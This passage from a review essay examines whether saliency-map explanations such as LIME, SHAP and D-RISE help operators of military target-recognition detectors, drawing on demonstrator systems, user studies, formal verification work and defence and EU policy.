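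An operator needs an explanation of one particular detection quickly, and most masking methods are too slow for live video. The explanation should also lead to better decisions. Stramandinoli and colleagues say the aim is to help operators know when to override the system. Deletion and insertion scores don't measure whether an explanation does this. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reports that automated scores of saliency map quality typically don't match the results of studies in which people use the maps.

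Trust is also a poor measure of whether explanations help operators. Suppose a detector reports 100 targets, of which 80 are real. Without maps, an operator accepts 72 of the real targets and 8 of the false ones, making 84 correct decisions. With maps, the operator accepts 76 real targets and 13 false ones. Agreement with the detector rises from 80% to 89%, but the operator makes only 83 correct decisions and accepts five more false targets.

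### The FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a European project to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter gradually from 2040. Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023), in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, describe a simulation that lets people try out AI-assisted targeting and then discuss the ethical questions it raises. The user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main forces to find air defence systems among civilian infrastructure. It works as follows:

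1. The software plays a synthetic video from Airbus's pilot training environment, with vehicles that follow a scripted scenario.
2. An Airbus recognition system detects and classifies the vehicles. A convolutional network extracts features, and a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, assigns the classes. Further software stabilises the tracks and places the vehicles on a map.
3. LIME makes a heat map of the image regions that mattered to the detection. The team needed a method of this kind because Airbus supplied the recognition system as a black box.
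4. The user sees the detections in the video and the heat map next to it.
5. The user confirms the detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation, and the software collects the user's reactions.

Osswald and colleagues present the heat map as a way to keep the operator in "meaningful control". But they report no test of the maps' faithfulness and no results on users' decisions, so the demonstrator only shows what such an interface could look like. Andres and colleagues found LIME much less faithful than D-RISE on a small object, which gives some reason to doubt the demonstrator's LIME maps. The interface loads these maps from a server during playback. If the team computed them beforehand, the demonstrator doesn't show that LIME could produce them fast enough during a real flight.

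The demonstrator would be well suited to testing how heat maps affect users' decisions, because its developers know what every vehicle in the scripted scenario is. They could add wrong detections, such as a bus labelled as a missile launcher, show the heat maps to only half of the users, and count how many wrong detections each group confirms.

### A YOLOv8 detector with SHAP on request

Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, propose a system called Digital Shield for finding military vehicles, aircraft, soldiers and other objects in drone and satellite images. A YOLOv8l detector runs continuously. The system computes a SHAP map only in three situations:

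- The detector reports a high-priority class, such as a tank, artillery or an aircraft.
- Its confidence falls in an uncertain range, for example between 0.4 and 0.6.
- The operator asks for an explanation.

The operator sees the map on a dashboard with the detection and its confidence.

In Al-Omari and colleagues' detection tests, Digital Shield reached a mean average precision of 92.3% at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 88.7% for YOLOv5s and 83.4% for Faster R-CNN. The comparison favours Digital Shield, because the team tuned its training settings over 50 rounds but used default settings for the other two, and because its YOLOv8l model is larger than YOLOv5s. The paper describes a split of 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, but its image counts correspond to about 84%, 11% and 5%.

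The system detects objects at 35 frames per second on an RTX A6000 graphics processor, but the paper does not report how long a SHAP map takes. If a map needed 1,000 detector runs, as in Mital and colleagues' study, and the detector did them one at a time at this speed, the operator would wait about 29 seconds. Running several masked images at once would shorten the wait. The first trigger could also overload the system. Ten tanks in view would produce 350 high-priority detections per second, so the software would need a rule to explain each tank only once.

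Al-Omari and colleagues expect the maps to help operators reject false alarms. In bright desert scenes, for example, a detector may mistake a shadow for a truck, and an operator who sees the shadow highlighted on the map would dismiss the alert. But a detector may also use the shadow of a real truck as evidence, and the operator would then dismiss a correct detection for the same reason. An operator may also accept a detection of the wrong vehicle because the map neatly covers the chassis.

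Al-Omari and colleagues report no faithfulness test and no experiment with operators. They argue that a single score would hide the different aspects of a good explanation, such as stability and usefulness to the operator. That is a reasonable objection to combining the measurements, but they could have reported each one separately. They leave operator studies to future work and propose measuring decision accuracy, decision time and whether operators' confidence matches their accuracy. They also warn that compressing the detector to run on a drone may change its SHAP maps, so any tests on the ground-station version would need to be repeated.

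### Experiments with people

The experiment closest to these two systems comes from mine hunting. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), operators classified sonar images of the seabed with help ranging from none to a neural network's answer with a heat map. An earlier version of the study, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the measurements as the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm and the time taken. The heat maps did not improve classification and made the operators slower, although half of the operators saw some use in them. The maps could still help operators catch errors, because a gain on images that the network got wrong could be offset in the average by an equal loss on the others.

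Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without the maps. Of these 47, 55% found that the maps helped, 30% that they hurt performance and 70% that they had no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions, and they don't measure the size of the effects. At least 62% of the 68 studies used laypeople, only six used experts in the subject of the images, and only about half reported a statistical analysis.

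Across the tasks studied, maps helped most consistently when people had to find a fault in the network. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022), participants decided whether to recommend a classifier for sale. With maps, they were less likely to recommend a biased classifier and more likely to recommend a normal one, although they did not fully reject the biased one.

In the 2022 study, maps helped people judge classifiers that used a spurious cue, but not classifiers that were trained on wrong labels, had their weights reset, or were given images from outside the training distribution. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the map and look only at the predicted label. The result for out-of-distribution images is discouraging for target recognition, where data shift is a main reason for wanting an explanation.

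Maps also did not help people understand why a network confused similar classes. Colin and co-workers (2022) asked participants in three experiments to predict a classifier's answers. The maps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it often confused two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. An operator might have the same problem with two personnel carriers if the detector uses the hull to identify both.

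When people had to classify the image themselves, which is closer to an operator's job, maps rarely helped, and then only with images that the network had classified correctly. In a medical study by Sayres and co-workers (2019), maps improved physicians' diagnoses when the disease was present but also led physicians to diagnose it in healthy patients. The corresponding error in target recognition would be to confirm a target where there is none.

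Several other studies found that maps made people agree with the network more often without making them more accurate. In one by Nguyen and co-workers (2021), maps had no overall effect on how well people classified similar dog breeds, and they made people worse at classifying images that had been altered to fool the network. Maehigashi and co-workers (2023) found that maps that highlighted sensible places could lead people to accept the network's answers whether or not they were correct. Improving the maps may therefore not solve the problem, because a map can highlight the right vehicle even when the detector gives it the wrong name.

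Digital Shield's second trigger would show maps for the detections in which the network has little confidence. This looks risky because Cau and co-workers (2023) found that maps made people agree more with a network's unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones. The study used simple classification tasks, so operators might behave differently, but the developers should test this before relying on the trigger.

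Better design may help somewhat. In a study by Famiglini and co-workers (2024), radiologists looking for bone fractures were more accurate with detailed maps than with coarse ones, although the effect appeared in only one group of participants. Maps were also consistently useful as feedback for people learning to distinguish similar categories, so they might be better used to train analysts to tell vehicles apart than for live targeting, at least where the network is known to be accurate.

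Almost all of these experiments used classifiers. No published experiment appears to have tested whether maps help military operators catch an object detector's errors. *From transparency to trust* (2026) describes plans for doctoral research on whether explanations help people trust defence detectors appropriately as the detectors' reliability changes, or make people rely on the detectors too much.

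### Are post-hoc methods good enough for safety-critical use?

Nearly all the methods used on detectors are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained network without changing how it makes decisions. Buhrmester, Muench, Bulatov and Arens (2026) assess them in *Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems*. According to the machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *AI explainability methods insufficient for safety-critical systems, study finds*, they argue that post-hoc methods may be insufficient because the explanations can be spurious and small changes to the input can make them unstable. They call for methods that identify causes, account for the physics of the sensor, and support assurance of the whole system.

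Other experiments support both criticisms. Clark and colleagues found that attribution maps highlighted a watermark almost regardless of whether the classifier had learned to use it, and D-RISE maps vary with the random masks. The case for using physics is more of a proposal, since no one seems to have shown that removing modelled radar echoes explains a detector more faithfully than blacking out pixels does.

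People can also deliberately manipulate explanations. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites attacks that made LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations.

One response is to demand a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) points out that attribution maps say nothing certain about how close an image is to being classified differently, and that some errors matter more than others. Confusing a stop sign with a 60 kph sign is more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign. The paper therefore certifies one classification against one dangerous alternative. In simplified form, if y is the predicted class and t the dangerous one, the guarantee is

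f_y(x′) > f_t(x′) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in the chosen features

where f gives the class scores and x is the original image. For an ambulance, an assessor could choose "military truck" as t. The guarantee would show that no small change to the chosen pixels could make the truck score overtake the ambulance score. But it covers small changes to one image, whereas snow or a new viewing angle changes the whole image a lot. A detector would also need a guarantee that the box stays on the ambulance.

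Giving up on explanations and testing only the outputs also has a weakness. If two detectors give the same results on every image from a test range, no analysis of those results can show that one recognises tanks by their shape and the other by the road. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes a similar, more general argument and claims to prove that monitoring predictions alone can't detect such failures better than chance. It proposes certifying a "competence envelope", the range of conditions in which both the system's answers and its reasons are trustworthy.

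In the example, however, moving the tank off the road would expose the difference without any explanation map, so tests on deliberately altered images can provide some of the evidence an assessor needs. The argument also shows that an assessor needs evidence about the network's reasons, but it does not show that current maps provide it.

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that an imperfect map may still reveal a real fault. The D-RISE maps revealed a detector's reliance on planted markers, and Müller found the most consistent benefits in bug finding. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such methods against a similar objection in medicine, that they only approximate a system's reasoning and so amount to rationalisations. The reply is convincing for debugging, because developers can check what the map suggests, but they do have to act on it. *Position*, a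 paper calling for stronger foundations in explainability research, complains that people often generate explanations and then discard them.

The reply is weaker for safety assessment, where finding no fault must also count as evidence that the detector is sound. Suppose 20% of detectors use a shortcut and a method reveals it in 70% of those. Even if the method never raises a false alarm, 7% of the detectors that look sound will still have a shortcut. The drop in risk from 20% to 7% is useful evidence, but calculating it requires knowing the method's 70% detection rate. That rate could be estimated by planting shortcuts in copies of the detector, although natural shortcuts such as clutter texture may be harder to reveal than planted ones.

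### What military policy and the EU AI Act require

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, in proportion to the possible consequences of a failure. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The directive doesn't prescribe saliency maps or any other explanation method, and it sets no threshold for faithfulness. A developer could meet the first requirement partly through documentation and tests, without explaining individual detections.

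The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a detector built only for targeting. It would cover the same detector if a police force used it. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and human overseers who can override the system and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It does not require a heat map, and the experiments Müller reviewed suggest that adding one could make that tendency worse.
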